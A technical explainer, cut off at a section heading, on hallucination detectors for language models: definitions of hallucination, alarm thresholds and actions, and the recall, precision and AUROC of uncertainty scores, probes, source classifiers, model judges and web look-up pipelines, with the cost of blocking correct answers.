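# Hallucination detectors in high-stakes use, and the conflict between accurate and helpful answers

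## What is a hallucination detector, and what happens when it raises an alarm?

A hallucination detector, also called a factuality monitor, is a program that estimates whether a statement by a language model is false or unsupported. Language models, which run chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce text by predicting one token (a word or a piece of one) after another, and the result can be fluent but wrong. Cloud companies offer detectors as an add-on to their models, and researchers have built others that read a model's internal activity while it writes. Both kinds are of interest to hospitals and law firms that want to use language models. A detector outputs a number but doesn't correct the statement, so someone has to decide beforehand which numbers count as an alarm and what the system does when one goes off.

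### False, or merely unsupported

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". For example, OpenAI's researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of the PhD dissertation by one of them, Adam Tauman Kalai, and got three different titles, all wrong. Each would have seemed plausible to someone who asked only once.

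NIST, the US standards agency, calls hallucination "confabulation" and defines it more broadly. In its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), the term also covers output that diverges from the prompt or other input, and output that contradicts what the model wrote earlier in the same context. Under this definition, a true statement can be a hallucination.

*The Map of Misbelief* (2025) describes a case in which a user provides a document that gives Google's founding year as 2001, and the assistant answers 1998. That answer is factual, because it agrees with the world, but it is not faithful, because the document doesn't support it. An answer of 2001 would have been faithful but wrong. For a pub quiz, 1998 is the better answer. For a lawyer who wants to know what a contract contains, or a doctor reading a summary of a patient's file, an unsupported answer is a defect even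 when it happens to be right, because the reader will believe that it came from the source.

*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) examined one-sentence summaries of news articles by the models of the day. It separated intrinsic hallucinations, which distort the source, from extrinsic ones, which add information that can't be inferred from it. More than 70% of the summaries contained hallucinations. Over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were erroneous, though such additions could in principle have been harmless background knowledge. These percentages come from models that are now obsolete. The two categories are still used, though authors define them somewhat differently.

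Researchers disagree about whether one word should cover both failures. *HalluLens* (2025), a set of tests for language models, separates hallucination from factuality. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) does the same, adopting an argument by Augenstein and colleagues that checking factuality requires an outside authority, whereas one can check for hallucination against the evidence the model was supposed to use. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) instead combine the existing definitions into one, which requires every test to specify its reference "world", such as a knowledge base or a source document.

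The broad definition suits an operator better because a wrong dose can harm a patient whichever kind of failure produced it. Under this definition, a hallucination is a plausible statement by a language model that is false or that its given sources do not support. The condition set by Liu and colleagues is also worth keeping, and anyone who sells a detector should be able to say what standard it uses to judge a statement false.

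Even with the reference fixed, evidence can support a statement, contradict it, or leave it undetermined (Belikova and Rykov, 2026, *Mycelium*), and a detector's makers have to decide how to label the undetermined ones. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained their detector on names, dates and citations that another model had looked up on the web. They counted "insufficient information" as hallucinated. The name of a real but obscure person whom the search failed to find would therefore have been labelled as hallucinated in the training data.

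### From a score to an alarm

*Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*, from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, describes a typical commercial product. The operator passes in a source, a question and the model's answer. In the worked example, the source gives the capitals of the UK and Japan, the question asks for the capital of Japan, and the answer, London, gets a low grounding score. (A separate relevance score deals with answers such as "The capital of UK is London", which the source supports but which don't answer the question.) If the threshold is set to 0.7, the service treats any answer that scores lower as a hallucination and blocks it.

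This product scores support, so a low score is bad, whereas many research detectors score risk, where a high score is bad. Changing the sign converts one kind of score into the other. The threshold usually means the score above which the detector raises an alarm.

Operators set the threshold. A sample configuration in NVIDIA's *Hallucinations & Fact-Checking*, the manual for its guardrail software, uses 0.5, and AWS suggests 0.7 as a starting point for conversational use. These thresholds cannot be compared directly because the two scores measure different things on different scales. Even the two versions of AWS's check can give the same answer different scores. The "Classic" version lowers the score for any information not stated in the source, including reasonable inferences. AWS advises customers who switch versions to test their thresholds again on their own data.

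What the detector scores also matters. Some detectors judge a whole response, some a stretch of words, and some a single claim, meaning one checkable statement within an answer. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in language-model applications, gives the example of a clinical answer that makes four claims, three of which are supported by a body of guidelines. The answer scores 0.75, below the support threshold of 0.85, so all of it goes to review, including the three supported claims. The detector by Obeso and colleagues scores every token as it appears, and in their question-answering experiment a single token above the threshold was enough to stop the answer. Under this rule, longer answers are more likely to be stopped by mistake because more tokens are scored.

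What happens next is up to the operator. The main options are these:

- Log the alarm and let the answer through. Amazon's product has a setting for this, which only returns the detection result.
- Warn the reader. NVIDIA's stock warning is that the answer "is prone to hallucination and may not be accurate".
- Block the answer and show a fixed message in its place.
- Abstain, which means declining to answer because the system is not sure enough. Obeso and colleagues had their system break off and output "I don't know".
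- Search again, with new documents and a fresh draft, or hand the draft to a slower and stronger checker.
- Call a human, who reads the draft before anyone acts on it.

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that checks an answer while the model is still writing it. The possible responses to an alarm include stopping the model, using a stronger checker and asking a human to review the answer. Blocking works only on text that has not yet reached the reader. AWS warns that when an application displays words as the model produces them, an irrelevant answer may appear on the screen before the service marks it.

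In practice, a blocked answer is hard to distinguish from an abstention. NVIDIA's default message for a blocked answer is "I don't know the answer to that", although the model did write an answer and the detector gave it a low score. The software can also block an answer without detecting a hallucination. If the model that checks an answer against its sources uses up its token budget before reaching a verdict, the software records a score of 0.0 and blocks the answer to be safe.

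### One hundred claims

Suppose that a model makes 100 claims, that 10 of them are hallucinations, and that a detector flags 16.

| | Hallucinations | Correct claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 7 | 9 | 16 |
| Not flagged | 3 | 81 | 84 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of all claims that are hallucinations, here 10%. Recall is the share of hallucinations that the detector flags, here 7 of 10, or 70%. The false-positive rate is the share of correct claims that it flags, here 9 of 90, or 10%. Those nine flags are false alarms. Precision is the share of flagged claims that are hallucinations, here 7 of 16, or about 44%.

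The false-positive rate is the share of correct claims that a detector flags, which is easy to confuse with the share of alarms that are false. In the table, the false-positive rate is 10%, but more than half of the alarms are false because correct claims outnumber hallucinations nine to one. The table's recall is realistic for this false-positive rate, since the best detectors that Obeso and colleagues built had roughly the same recall at that rate on long answers.

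Moving the threshold changes every number in the table except the base rate and the other totals in the bottom row, but it doesn't make the detector better at telling hallucinations from correct claims. If three missed hallucinations are too many, an operator can lower the threshold on a risk score, and the detector might then flag 9 of the 10. It would also flag more correct claims, perhaps 27 of the 90, and precision would drop to 25%.

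The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures that ability. Pairing each of the 10 hallucinations with each of the 90 correct claims gives 900 pairs, and the AUROC is the fraction of those pairs in which the hallucination has the higher risk score. If there are 810 such pairs, the AUROC is 0.9. Guessing gives about 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Researchers like the AUROC because it does not depend on a choice of threshold. But an operator has to choose one, and two detectors with equal AUROCs can differ a good deal at the threshold a hospital would use.

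If each claim is the whole answer to one question and the system withholds every answer the detector flags, coverage, the share of questions the system answers, falls from 100% to 84%. Selective accuracy, the share of the answers given that are correct, rises from 90% to about 96% (81 of 84), but the system also withholds nine correct answers.

A system is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. A detector can rank hallucinations above correct claims without being well calibrated. If it gave every hallucination a risk score of 0.52 and every correct claim 0.51, it would have an AUROC of 1, but its scores would be useless as probabilities.

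### Abstention and refusal

*Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of response that can look alike. A model abstains when it lacks a sufficient basis for a reliable answer, for instance because evidence is missing or the question rests on a false premise. It refuses when the request is harmful or disallowed, even if it could comply. A pharmacist's AI assistant would be abstaining if it declined to give a dose for infants because its guidelines cover only adults, and refusing if it declined to explain how to forge a prescription. Adding a paediatric guideline should allow it to answer the dosing question, but no added document should lead it to help with the forgery.

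Many authors use these terms more loosely. The survey *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) defines abstention as any refusal to answer, including a refusal because of harm. It also describes partial abstention, in which a model declines to answer but then offers a guess. The user study *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) uses "refusals" for what Lim and colleagues would call abstentions.

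Detectors can also mistake abstentions for hallucinations. An abstention contains no claim about the world, so it cannot be a hallucination. But in *MAM-AI* (2026), an evaluation of a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, the detector marked refusals and incomplete answers as failures. The project had to run a second model over every flag to separate these from real hallucinations. If the system blocks flagged answers, flagging an abstention does little harm, since one non-answer replaces another. However, it distorts the statistics, because an assistant that abstained more often would appear to hallucinate more.

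### High stakes, and two ways to do harm

A setting is high-stakes when errors cause serious harm, are hard to reverse or are hard for the reader to notice. Article 7 of the EU AI Act has criteria close to the first two conditions. Before adding a use of AI to the Act's high-risk list, the European Commission must consider, among other things, how intense the harm could be, whether the people affected can realistically opt out, and whether the outcome is "easily corrigible or reversible". Under the Act, outcomes with an adverse impact on health, safety or fundamental rights never count as easily corrigible or reversible. NIST gives the example of a faulty summary of a patient's records that leads a doctor to the wrong diagnosis or treatment.

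The criteria in Article 7 do not include how visible an error is, but with language models visibility matters at least as much. NIST warns that a model may invent citations or reasoning to support its answer, so a reader who looks for reassurance will find it. Careful readers still catch many errors. *For the record*, a review of AI-drafted clinical notes, reports that human checking reduced clinically significant errors in notes from speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Omissions are harder to catch because the clinician has to notice that something is missing. A detector that scores statements cannot help with omissions because there is no statement to score.

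The same assistant can be low-stakes for one user and high-stakes for another. A lawyer can look up a doubtful citation in a minute. But if a public service's assistant wrongly tells someone that they do not qualify for a benefit, and they never apply, they may not find out about the mistake.

A hallucination detector can do harm in two ways in a high-stakes setting. If it misses a hallucination, the error reaches a person who may act on it, and who may trust the answer more than they would have without a detector because no alarm was raised. Schirmer and colleagues call this a sense of false security. If the detector raises a false alarm and the system blocks a correct answer, a nurse who needed a dose gets "I don't know" and has to look elsewhere or go without. Moving the alarm threshold reduces one harm but increases the other. Obeso and colleagues found that their system had to give up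 about half of its correct answers to reduce hallucinations by a meaningful amount, which they judged impractical for users who expect both accuracy and help.

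## How do the main kinds of detector work, and how often are they right?

A system loses fewer correct answers when its detector is better at distinguishing them from hallucinations, which depends on the evidence the detector uses. Some detectors use the probabilities or internal activity of the model that wrote the answer. Others compare the answer with a document, ask another language model for a verdict, or look up each claim on the web. No kind is best in every setting. On long answers, one of the strongest detectors finds about 70% of hallucinations at a false-positive rate of 10%, while some popular methods find fewer than 40%.

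### Uncertainty scores and semantic entropy

A language model assigns a probability to every token it could write next. The simplest detectors turn these probabilities into a risk score, which is higher when the tokens in an answer were less likely. This takes almost no extra computation if the company that runs the model shares the probabilities, and it can catch small slips. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) describe a finance question whose answer was December 15, 2022. The model got only the year wrong. On questions of that kind, token probabilities were usually the most useful signal.

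The trouble is that a correct answer can also contain unlikely tokens, simply because there were many ways to phrase it. Semantic entropy, which Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar proposed in 2023, measures uncertainty about meaning instead:

1. Ask the model the same question several times, often five or ten, with enough randomness that the answers can differ.
2. Group the answers that mean the same thing. One way is to put two answers together if a second model finds that each implies the other.
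3. Work out the share *p* of answers in each group, and compute the entropy, −Σ *p* log *p*.

The entropy is 0 if all ten answers agree, 0.61 if seven name one city and three name another, and 2.30 if all ten differ. A chatbot gave OpenAI's researchers three different titles for one dissertation, and those answers would have had high entropy.

Semantic entropy fails when a model makes the same mistake every time, because ten identical wrong answers also score 0. In tests by Pawar and colleagues, all the sampled answers fell into one group for 39% of the hallucinated questions in a set of ambiguous trivia, and for 99% in a set of synthetic financial texts full of similar names and figures. Token probabilities help with some of these cases. But depending on the dataset, 21% to 56% of the single-group hallucinations had lower token uncertainty than the typical correct answer, so neither signal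 was much use for detecting them. Semantic entropy can also raise false alarms. A model that says a criminal jury has 6 people, and then 12, may be right both times, because the number depends on the jurisdiction.

The methods performed poorly on GPT-5.4, the newest model in that study. Standard semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.62 on the seven datasets, and was no better than guessing on four of them. The best of thirteen methods on each dataset reached between 0.67 and 0.81, but choosing the best method after seeing the results overstates how well the methods work, and no dataset had more than 200 questions. However, GPT-5.4 returned the probability of only one candidate per token instead of the five the researchers had requested, which weakened the token scores. An operator who has labelled examples from their own field can train a classifier on both signals together. Across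 all the models, this classifier was best or joint best in 11 of 26 comparisons and within 0.05 of the best AUROC in 20.

Sampling is also slow, and takes five to ten times as much computation as writing the answer once, according to figures cited in *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026). Grouping by meaning works better for short answers than long ones, because two long answers can agree on some claims and differ on others.

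Asking the model how sure it is takes much less computation, but its reply is a poor guide to whether the answer is right. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets. For one small Llama model, stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.58, while methods that compared several sampled answers reached 0.68 to 0.69.

### Probes on a model's internal activity

Each layer of a language model turns a token into a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. A probe is a small classifier that takes a hidden state and returns a risk score. Probes are usually linear, which means they multiply each number by a fixed weight, add up the results and convert the sum into a probability. Researchers fit the weights on answers already labelled as correct or hallucinated.

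Most earlier work used short trivia answers. Obeso and colleagues wanted a probe for long answers, in which true and false details can share a sentence. That required labels for individual tokens, and entities such as names and dates suit this because they have a clear beginning and end. The researchers took 2,280 prompts from the existing LongFact set and added about ten times as many new ones, on topics ranging from viral DNA to landmark court cases. The prompts asked for as many specific details as possible, to give a model many chances to invent some. Claude 4 Sonnet looked up and labelled the entities in each answer. The researchers trained the main probes on about 25,000 answers from five models.

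A label for a whole entity is a crude guide to its tokens. In "born in 2002", perhaps only the final "02" is wrong, and a probe that learned from every token equally would learn to give high scores to "born" and "in". The training objective therefore has two parts:

loss = (1 − ω) Σ *w* · BCE(token label, token score) + ω Σ BCE(entity label, highest token score in the entity)

Binary cross-entropy (BCE) is a penalty that grows as the score moves away from the label. The weight *w* is 10 for tokens inside an entity and 1 for the rest, because ordinary text would otherwise outweigh the entities. The second part, the span-max loss, uses only the highest token score in each entity, so a hallucinated entity needs just one high-scoring token, while a correct entity needs every token to score low. During training ω rises from 0 to 1, so the probe first learns from all tokens and later concentrates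 on the highest-scoring token in each entity.

The team also built a version with LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights inserted into the model's layers. Adapters improve detection but can change what the model writes, so the team added a penalty for departing from the original model's output. With the penalty, the AUROC on an 8-billion-parameter Llama was still 0.89 and the model's behaviour hardly changed.

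The table gives results for the larger Llama-3.3-70B. Each cell has the AUROC, followed by recall at a 10% false-positive rate.

| Test set | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long answers) | 0.71, 39% | 0.87, 65% | 0.90, 72% |
| HealthBench (long medical answers) | 0.60, 26% | 0.87, 65% | 0.91, 71% |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.81, 55% | 0.95, 86% | 0.98, 95% |
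| MATH (worked solutions) | 0.79, 40% | 0.86, 69% | 0.88, 65% |

On long answers, the probes did far better than semantic entropy, but in an answer with 40 correct entities and five invented ones, the LoRA probe would on average flag about four of the correct entities and four of the invented ones. Trivia is easier because each answer has a single entity to score and a known right answer to label it with. The MATH result is more surprising, since the researchers had not trained the probes on mathematics.

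These figures assume that the labels, which a language model produced, are correct. To check them, Obeso and colleagues planted 904 errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages. Their labelling system caught 729 of the errors (80.6%) and wrongly marked 15.8% of the unchanged entities as hallucinated. A person who independently labelled 50 entities agreed with the system on 84% of them. If the system erred at the same rates as in the planted test on text where one entity in ten was false, nearly two thirds of its "hallucinated" labels would be on correct entities. If three in ten were false, just under a third would be. Some of the probe's apparent mistakes are therefore probably labelling mistakes, and some of its apparent successes are probably mistakes, so the true recall could be higher or lower than the table suggests.

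The probe can also miss false claims about real entities, and better entity labels would not fix this. "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1911" is false because her 1911 prize was for chemistry, but every entity in the sentence is real and only the relation between them is wrong. The labelling system sometimes marked a whole phrase in such cases, so the probe may catch a few. The researchers also did not design the probe to find contradictions between an answer and a supplied document, which is what a law firm summarising contracts would mostly want.

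The main advantage of probes is speed, because they use hidden states that the model computes anyway. In *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026), probes took between 1.3 and 6.7 milliseconds, while generating the answer took 4.3 seconds. Ant Group's *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) offers ready-made probes for 29 open models and reports a running overhead of under 0.5%. Its training method needs only one label per answer and gives more weight to tokens that already look risky. This weighting serves much the same purpose as the span-max loss. *Features as Rewards* (2026) uses one probe to find where an entity begins and ends and another to classify it.

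Companies with closed models do not usually give customers the hidden states, but an operator can run the finished text through an open model and probe that one instead. When Obeso's team tried probes on text by other models, the AUROC typically dropped by only 0.02 to 0.04. However, every probe did worse on text from larger models. The researchers think this is because a small model may lack the knowledge to recognise that a larger one is right.

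Other recent detectors with a published recall look weaker, although the tests differ. In *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026), a hidden-state detector flagged 56.9% of wrong answers to science questions at a false-positive rate of 29.7%. Its precision was 85%, but flagging every answer would have given about 75%, because three quarters of the answers were wrong. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) describes a detector for a diffusion language model, which fills in a whole answer over many steps instead of writing from left to right. The detector uses signs such as how the draft changes between steps. With a false-positive rate of up to 30%, recall was 66%, 69% and 88% on three sets of questions, and half of the detections came within roughly the first fifth of the process. Early warning is useful, but few users would accept warnings on nearly a third of correct answers.

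### Classifiers that compare an answer with its source

When there is a source document, a detector only has to check whether the document supports the answer. A classifier that does this can be small because it needs little general knowledge. LettuceDetect, an open-source example, takes the source, the question and the answer, and labels each token of the answer as supported or unsupported. Its developers trained it on RAGTruth, a collection of nearly 18,000 answers by six models in which human annotators marked the unsupported words.

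Rathmayr and colleagues tested the larger version of LettuceDetect on 2,700 RAGTruth answers. It had an AUROC of 0.864 and an F1 of 0.79, and took 81 milliseconds per answer. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only when both are. The researchers then built probes for the same task, using the hidden states of open models that had not written the answers. The probes had AUROCs between 0.879 and 0.894, and averaging the best probe's score with LettuceDetect's raised the AUROC to 0.924. When the researchers asked the same open models whether each answer contained anything unsupported, the AUROC was between 0.42 and 0.73. In these fairly small models, the hidden states were therefore a much better guide than their answers when asked directly.

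The best probe's F1 depended heavily on which model had written the answer. On the whole test set, where about 35% of answers contained unsupported content, its F1 was 0.76 at the default threshold. On answers from the two models that hallucinated only about 10% of the time, its F1 fell to 0.40.

HaluGate, which the open-source project vLLM introduced in December 2025, puts a token classifier inside a longer process. It is meant for assistants that call tools, such as a database, and it treats whatever the tool returned as the source. In vLLM's example, a tool gives the construction dates of the Eiffel Tower as 1887–1889 and its height as 330 metres, and the model answers 1950 and 500 metres. The steps are these:

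1. A classifier decides whether the prompt asks for facts at all. A request for a poem skips the rest. This step takes about 12 milliseconds, and the classifier was right on 96.4% of the validation data.
2. A second classifier scores each token of the answer against the source. Software then merges neighbouring flagged tokens into spans, here "1950" and "500 meters".
3. An entailment model, which judges whether one text follows from another, compares each flagged span with the source. If the source implies the span, HaluGate drops the flag as a false alarm. A contradiction gets a high severity score and a merely unsupported span gets a medium one.

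The second step alone had an F1 of 59%. It missed nearly half of the hallucinations, and about a third of its flags were false. The developers tried to train a single model that would also identify what was wrong with each token, but its F1 was only 21.7%, so they used a separate entailment model for that task.

The third step can raise precision but not recall, because it receives only the spans that the second step has flagged. About half of the hallucinations will still get through unless the operator lowers the threshold in the second step and uses the third to remove the extra false alarms. vLLM's claim that the design makes "a mediocre detector into an actionable system" is plausible, but vLLM gives no accuracy figure for the whole process.

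The whole check usually adds 76 milliseconds, but it can take 162 in slow cases and about 365 for a source of 16,000 tokens. If no tool supplied a source, HaluGate can only attach a warning that the answer is unverified. No detector in this family can verify an answer without a source, and all of them will pass an error that the source contains, such as the wrong founding year for Google.

### Language models as judges

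A judge is a language model used to decide whether an answer contains a given kind of error. Its input is the answer and, if there is one, the source. It needs no training data or access to another model's internals, so anyone can set one up. It can also check for errors that a narrow classifier wasn't built to find, such as a conclusion that contradicts an earlier step. Its weakness is that it may hallucinate too.

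*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) compared the general-purpose model gpt-6-sol with five decision models. A decision model picks one of a fixed set of verdicts and returns a probability for each. It is fast and cheap to run because it does not write text. The researchers tested all six models on 9,852 items covering five kinds of error. They scored them by balanced accuracy, which is the average of recall (the share of items with errors that the judge flags) and the share of clean items that it passes.

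The best decision models kept up with gpt-6-sol on some kinds of error. On fabricated facts the top score was 82.7%, against 82.1% for gpt-6-sol, and on conflicts with a source the two sides tied at 82.7%. They fell behind by about 4 points on answers that contradict themselves and by 8 on answers that ignore instructions. (The latter are not hallucinations in the sense used here.)

On conflicts with a source, gpt-6-sol and a decision model called pplx tied on balanced accuracy, but their error rates were very different. Recall was 68.5% for pplx and 94.1% for gpt-6-sol, and the false-positive rates were 3.2% and 28.8%. If 10 of 100 answers contained a hallucination, pplx would catch about seven and raise three false alarms, while gpt-6-sol would catch nine and raise 26. A hospital and a shopping site could reasonably choose different detectors, and balanced accuracy would not help either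 of them decide.

Checking the 2,675 answers in that part of the test cost about $11 with gpt-6-sol and 9 cents with pplx. Across the study, decision models replied in 0.2 to 0.6 seconds, and gpt-6-sol replied in 1.6 to 2.6 seconds.

The researchers also tried a cascade, in which the best decision model passes its least confident decisions to the next model. It scored 82% to 85% on three kinds of error, equal to or slightly above gpt-6-sol, for 1% to 3% of the cost. They chose the settings on the same data they reported on, but a check with held-out data lowered the scores by at most about half a point. The cascade did not help with self-contradictions.

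Cascades rely on the judge being less confident when it is wrong, but gpt-6-sol's confidence was a poor guide to its errors. It gave a confidence of at least 0.9 for 88% of all its verdicts and for 69% of its wrong ones. An operator who sent only the verdicts below 0.9 to a human would therefore miss most of its mistakes. The decision models were mostly less overconfident, but their confidence also separated right verdicts from wrong ones only moderately well.

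Few language models are strong judges of hallucination. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, a November 2026 test in Chinese and English, found that Gemini 3.1 Pro identified hallucinations with about 84% accuracy, while most other models scored between 50% and 70%. Nearly all were worse at locating an error than at noticing it. Records of AI agents at work were harder to judge, with a best accuracy of 72% in English and 65% in Chinese.

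### Splitting an answer into claims and looking each one up

Without a source or a search engine, a judge can check claims only against its own knowledge. In *EAVer*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 check long answers this way. It accepted 69% of the unsupported claims as true on one set of answers and 42% on another. Smaller models accepted nearly everything.

Look-up pipelines try to fix this by checking answers against evidence. SAFE, a well-known example, uses a language model to split an answer into individual facts, searches the web for each one, and has the model judge each fact against the results. Later systems change parts of this process. According to *ElementCheck* (2026), VeriScore extracts only claims that can be checked, which excludes opinions, while FaStFact skips the search for claims that a model is already confident about and collects longer passages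 of evidence, because search snippets often contain too little information. Splitting an answer can also introduce errors. "He moved there in 1962" can't be checked until the pipeline fills in who moved and where, and if it fills these in wrongly, it will check a claim that wasn't in the answer.

Zheng and colleagues ran several pipelines on the same two test sets and built their own, EAVer. EAVer groups claims about the same person or thing and searches for evidence only if its verdict on at least one of them is uncertain. It keeps a short summary of the evidence for checking later claims. The table gives the share of unsupported claims that each system accepted, which is 100% minus recall.

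| System | Searches per answer | Accepted, VeriFastScore data | Accepted, FaStFact-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, no search | 0 | 69% | 42% |
| SAFE | 107 | 64% | 66% |
| FActScore | 36 | 57% | 47% |
| VeriScore | 19 | 55% | 50% |
| VeriFastScore | 16 | 38% | 36% |
| EAVer | 3 | 42% | 36% |

More searching did not mean better checking. SAFE made over a hundred searches per answer and still accepted about two thirds of the unsupported claims. On FaStFact-Bench, which human annotators labeled, Claude Opus 4.8 without any search beat three of the five pipelines. Even the best systems accepted more than a third of unsupported claims. The comparison does not include false-positive rates, so it does not show how many correct claims the systems flagged.

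One look-up system, the labeller that Obeso and colleagues used, has figures for both recall and false positives. It is a language model with web search, and it caught 80.6% of planted errors with a false-positive rate of 15.8%. Planted errors may be easier to find than a model's own, because the correct version is on Wikipedia.

These pipelines are usually too slow for live conversation, because a single sentence can produce tens of claims, each needing its own searches and model calls. They are better suited to checking a document that will be filed the next day. A web search also can't check claims about a patient's medication history or the terms of a private contract.

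### Comparisons across the families

Few studies have run methods from several families on the same answers. *HalluScan* (Cherif, May 2026) did so with six methods and 600 answers. The cost column shows the number of extra language model runs per question.

| Method | AUROC | Extra model runs |
|---|---|---|
| Self-evaluation (the model rates its own claims) | 0.688 | 5 |
| Self-consistency (agreement among sampled answers) | 0.638 | 5 |
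| Entailment classifier | 0.584 | 0 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.527 | 5 |
| Language model as judge | 0.510 | not given |
| Look-up with retrieved evidence | 0.454 | 0 |

Cherif also tested a router that sends low-risk questions to the entailment classifier and the rest to one of the top two methods. It needed about three runs per question instead of five, and its estimated AUROC of 0.634 is close to that of self-consistency, though Cherif describes the estimate as an upper bound. The zero for look-up is misleading because it leaves out the searches.

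The ranking is weak evidence about large models. All four models tested had between 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, and on one of the three question sets they produced only five hallucinations in 200 answers. The more useful finding is that three methods, including semantic entropy, tended to give higher risk scores to correct answers than to wrong ones. The small models often repeated the same popular misconception, while their correct answers varied. Cherif reversed these scores before computing the table, which lowered the look-up method's overall AUROC from 0.546 to 0.454. An operator without labelled examples would not have known that the scores needed reversing.

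Li and colleagues used somewhat larger open models, and their rankings also changed with the model and the task. On one Llama model, methods that use only text, methods that use probabilities and methods that use hidden states each had an average AUROC of 0.66. Methods of the same kind differed much more, with two hidden-state methods averaging 0.75 and 0.57 on that model. Access to a model's internals raises the best achievable score, but a badly chosen probe is no better than comparing a few sampled answers. The best detector reached 0.93 on tool calls, but none scored above 0.70 on summaries.

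Most published evidence on the strongest models of late 2026 measures how well they work as judges, often of text that older models wrote. For example, gpt-6-sol and pplx tied on RAGTruth, which includes some answers by GPT-4. Figures for recall at a stated false-positive rate on the newest models' own answers are hard to find. It is also unclear whether such answers are harder to check. Obeso's probes did worse on text from larger models, but in the study by Pawar and colleagues, the lowest scores were for the older Llama 3.3 70B. For that model, the AUROC of the best method on each dataset averaged only 0.64.

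## How many correct answers are lost when a detector blocks the wrong ones?

If a system blocks every answer that its detector flags, the share of correct answers it loses equals the detector's false-positive rate. Removing most of the wrong answers can require a rate much higher than 10%. In a test by Obeso and colleagues, a probe removed 83% of a model's wrong answers along with 55% of its correct ones, and about half of the remaining answers were wrong. Newer models know more, so they can answer more questions with fewer mistakes, although one popular measure of hallucination partly obscures this.

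### The curve of accuracy against coverage

The earlier example had 100 claims, 10 of them hallucinations. If each claim is again the whole answer to one question, coverage without a detector is 100% and selective accuracy is 90%. The operator lowers the threshold on the risk score step by step, which blocks the riskiest answers first, and plots selective accuracy against coverage at each step. The two thresholds from the earlier example give two more points on the curve.

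| Coverage | Correct answers given | Wrong answers given | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| 84% | 81 | 3 | 96% |
| 64% | 63 | 1 | 98% |

The first step blocks seven wrong answers and nine correct ones. The second blocks two more wrong answers and 18 more correct ones. The number of correct answers lost for each wrong one blocked tends to rise like this because the detector blocks the easiest hallucinations to spot first, and the rest have scores much like those of correct answers.

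If a detector's scores are unrelated to whether answers are correct, blocking 16 of the 100 answers removes about 14 correct ones and 2 wrong ones. Selective accuracy stays at about 90% however many answers are blocked, so the curve is flat. With a good detector, the curve climbs steeply as coverage falls. A perfect detector would block the ten wrong answers first, reaching 100% accuracy at 90% coverage, and any further blocking would remove only correct answers.

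A short formula links the curve to recall (*R*) and the false-positive rate (*F*):

odds of a correct answer after blocking = odds before × (1 − *F*) / (1 − *R*)

At the first threshold, the detector blocks 10% of correct answers (*F* = 0.1) and 70% of wrong ones (*R* = 0.7). If it starts with 90 correct answers and 10 wrong ones, 81 correct and 3 wrong remain, so the odds that an answer is correct triple from 9:1 to 27:1.

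According to *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), El-Yaniv and Wiener described the trade-off for classifiers in 2010, and Geifman and El-Yaniv extended it to deep neural networks in 2017. Researchers usually plot risk, the share of given answers that are wrong, so their curves slope the other way.

### A probe on SimpleQA

SimpleQA is a set of short factual questions, and its graders mark each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Obeso and colleagues used it for the experiment mentioned earlier, in which they replaced an answer with "I don't know" if even one token scored above the LoRA probe's threshold.

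Without the detector, Llama-3.3-70B answered nearly 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Lowering the threshold made it answer fewer questions but get a larger share of them right. At a threshold of 0.5, it answered 19.1% of the questions and got 50.4% of those right.

The researchers reported the same two rates for four other models. Multiplying them gives the number of correct and wrong answers per 1,000 questions, with and without the detector.

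| Model | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 212 → 96 | 549 → 95 | 55% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 55 → 29 | 240 → 47 | 48% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 54 → 21 | 544 → 71 | 61% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20 → 11 | 81 → 11 | 46% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 44 → 13 | 750 → 99 | 71% |

These losses fit the researchers' conclusion that meaningfully reducing hallucinations means losing about half of the correct answers. Blocking removed between 80% and 87% of the wrong answers. But for the two Llama models, about half of the remaining answers were still wrong, and for the other three models, well over half were.

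The fall in coverage from 76% to 19% makes the detector look worse than it is. Llama-3.3-70B answered only 212 of every 1,000 questions correctly, so even a perfect detector would have reduced coverage to 21%. The real detector let through about as many answers, but about half of them were wrong. It still did much better than chance. It blocked 55% of the correct answers, while blocking answers at random until coverage reached 19% would have blocked 75% of them.

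The same kind of probe did far better on TriviaQA, where it found 95% of the wrong answers at a false-positive rate of 10%. Part of the gap probably comes from the test's design. The researchers asked the model each trivia question five times and kept only the questions it got right every time or wrong every time, which removed the borderline cases. They also scored only the words that gave the answer, while on SimpleQA a high score on any token stopped the response. The TriviaQA figures are therefore a poor guide to how the probe performs on real questions.

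### Milder filtering

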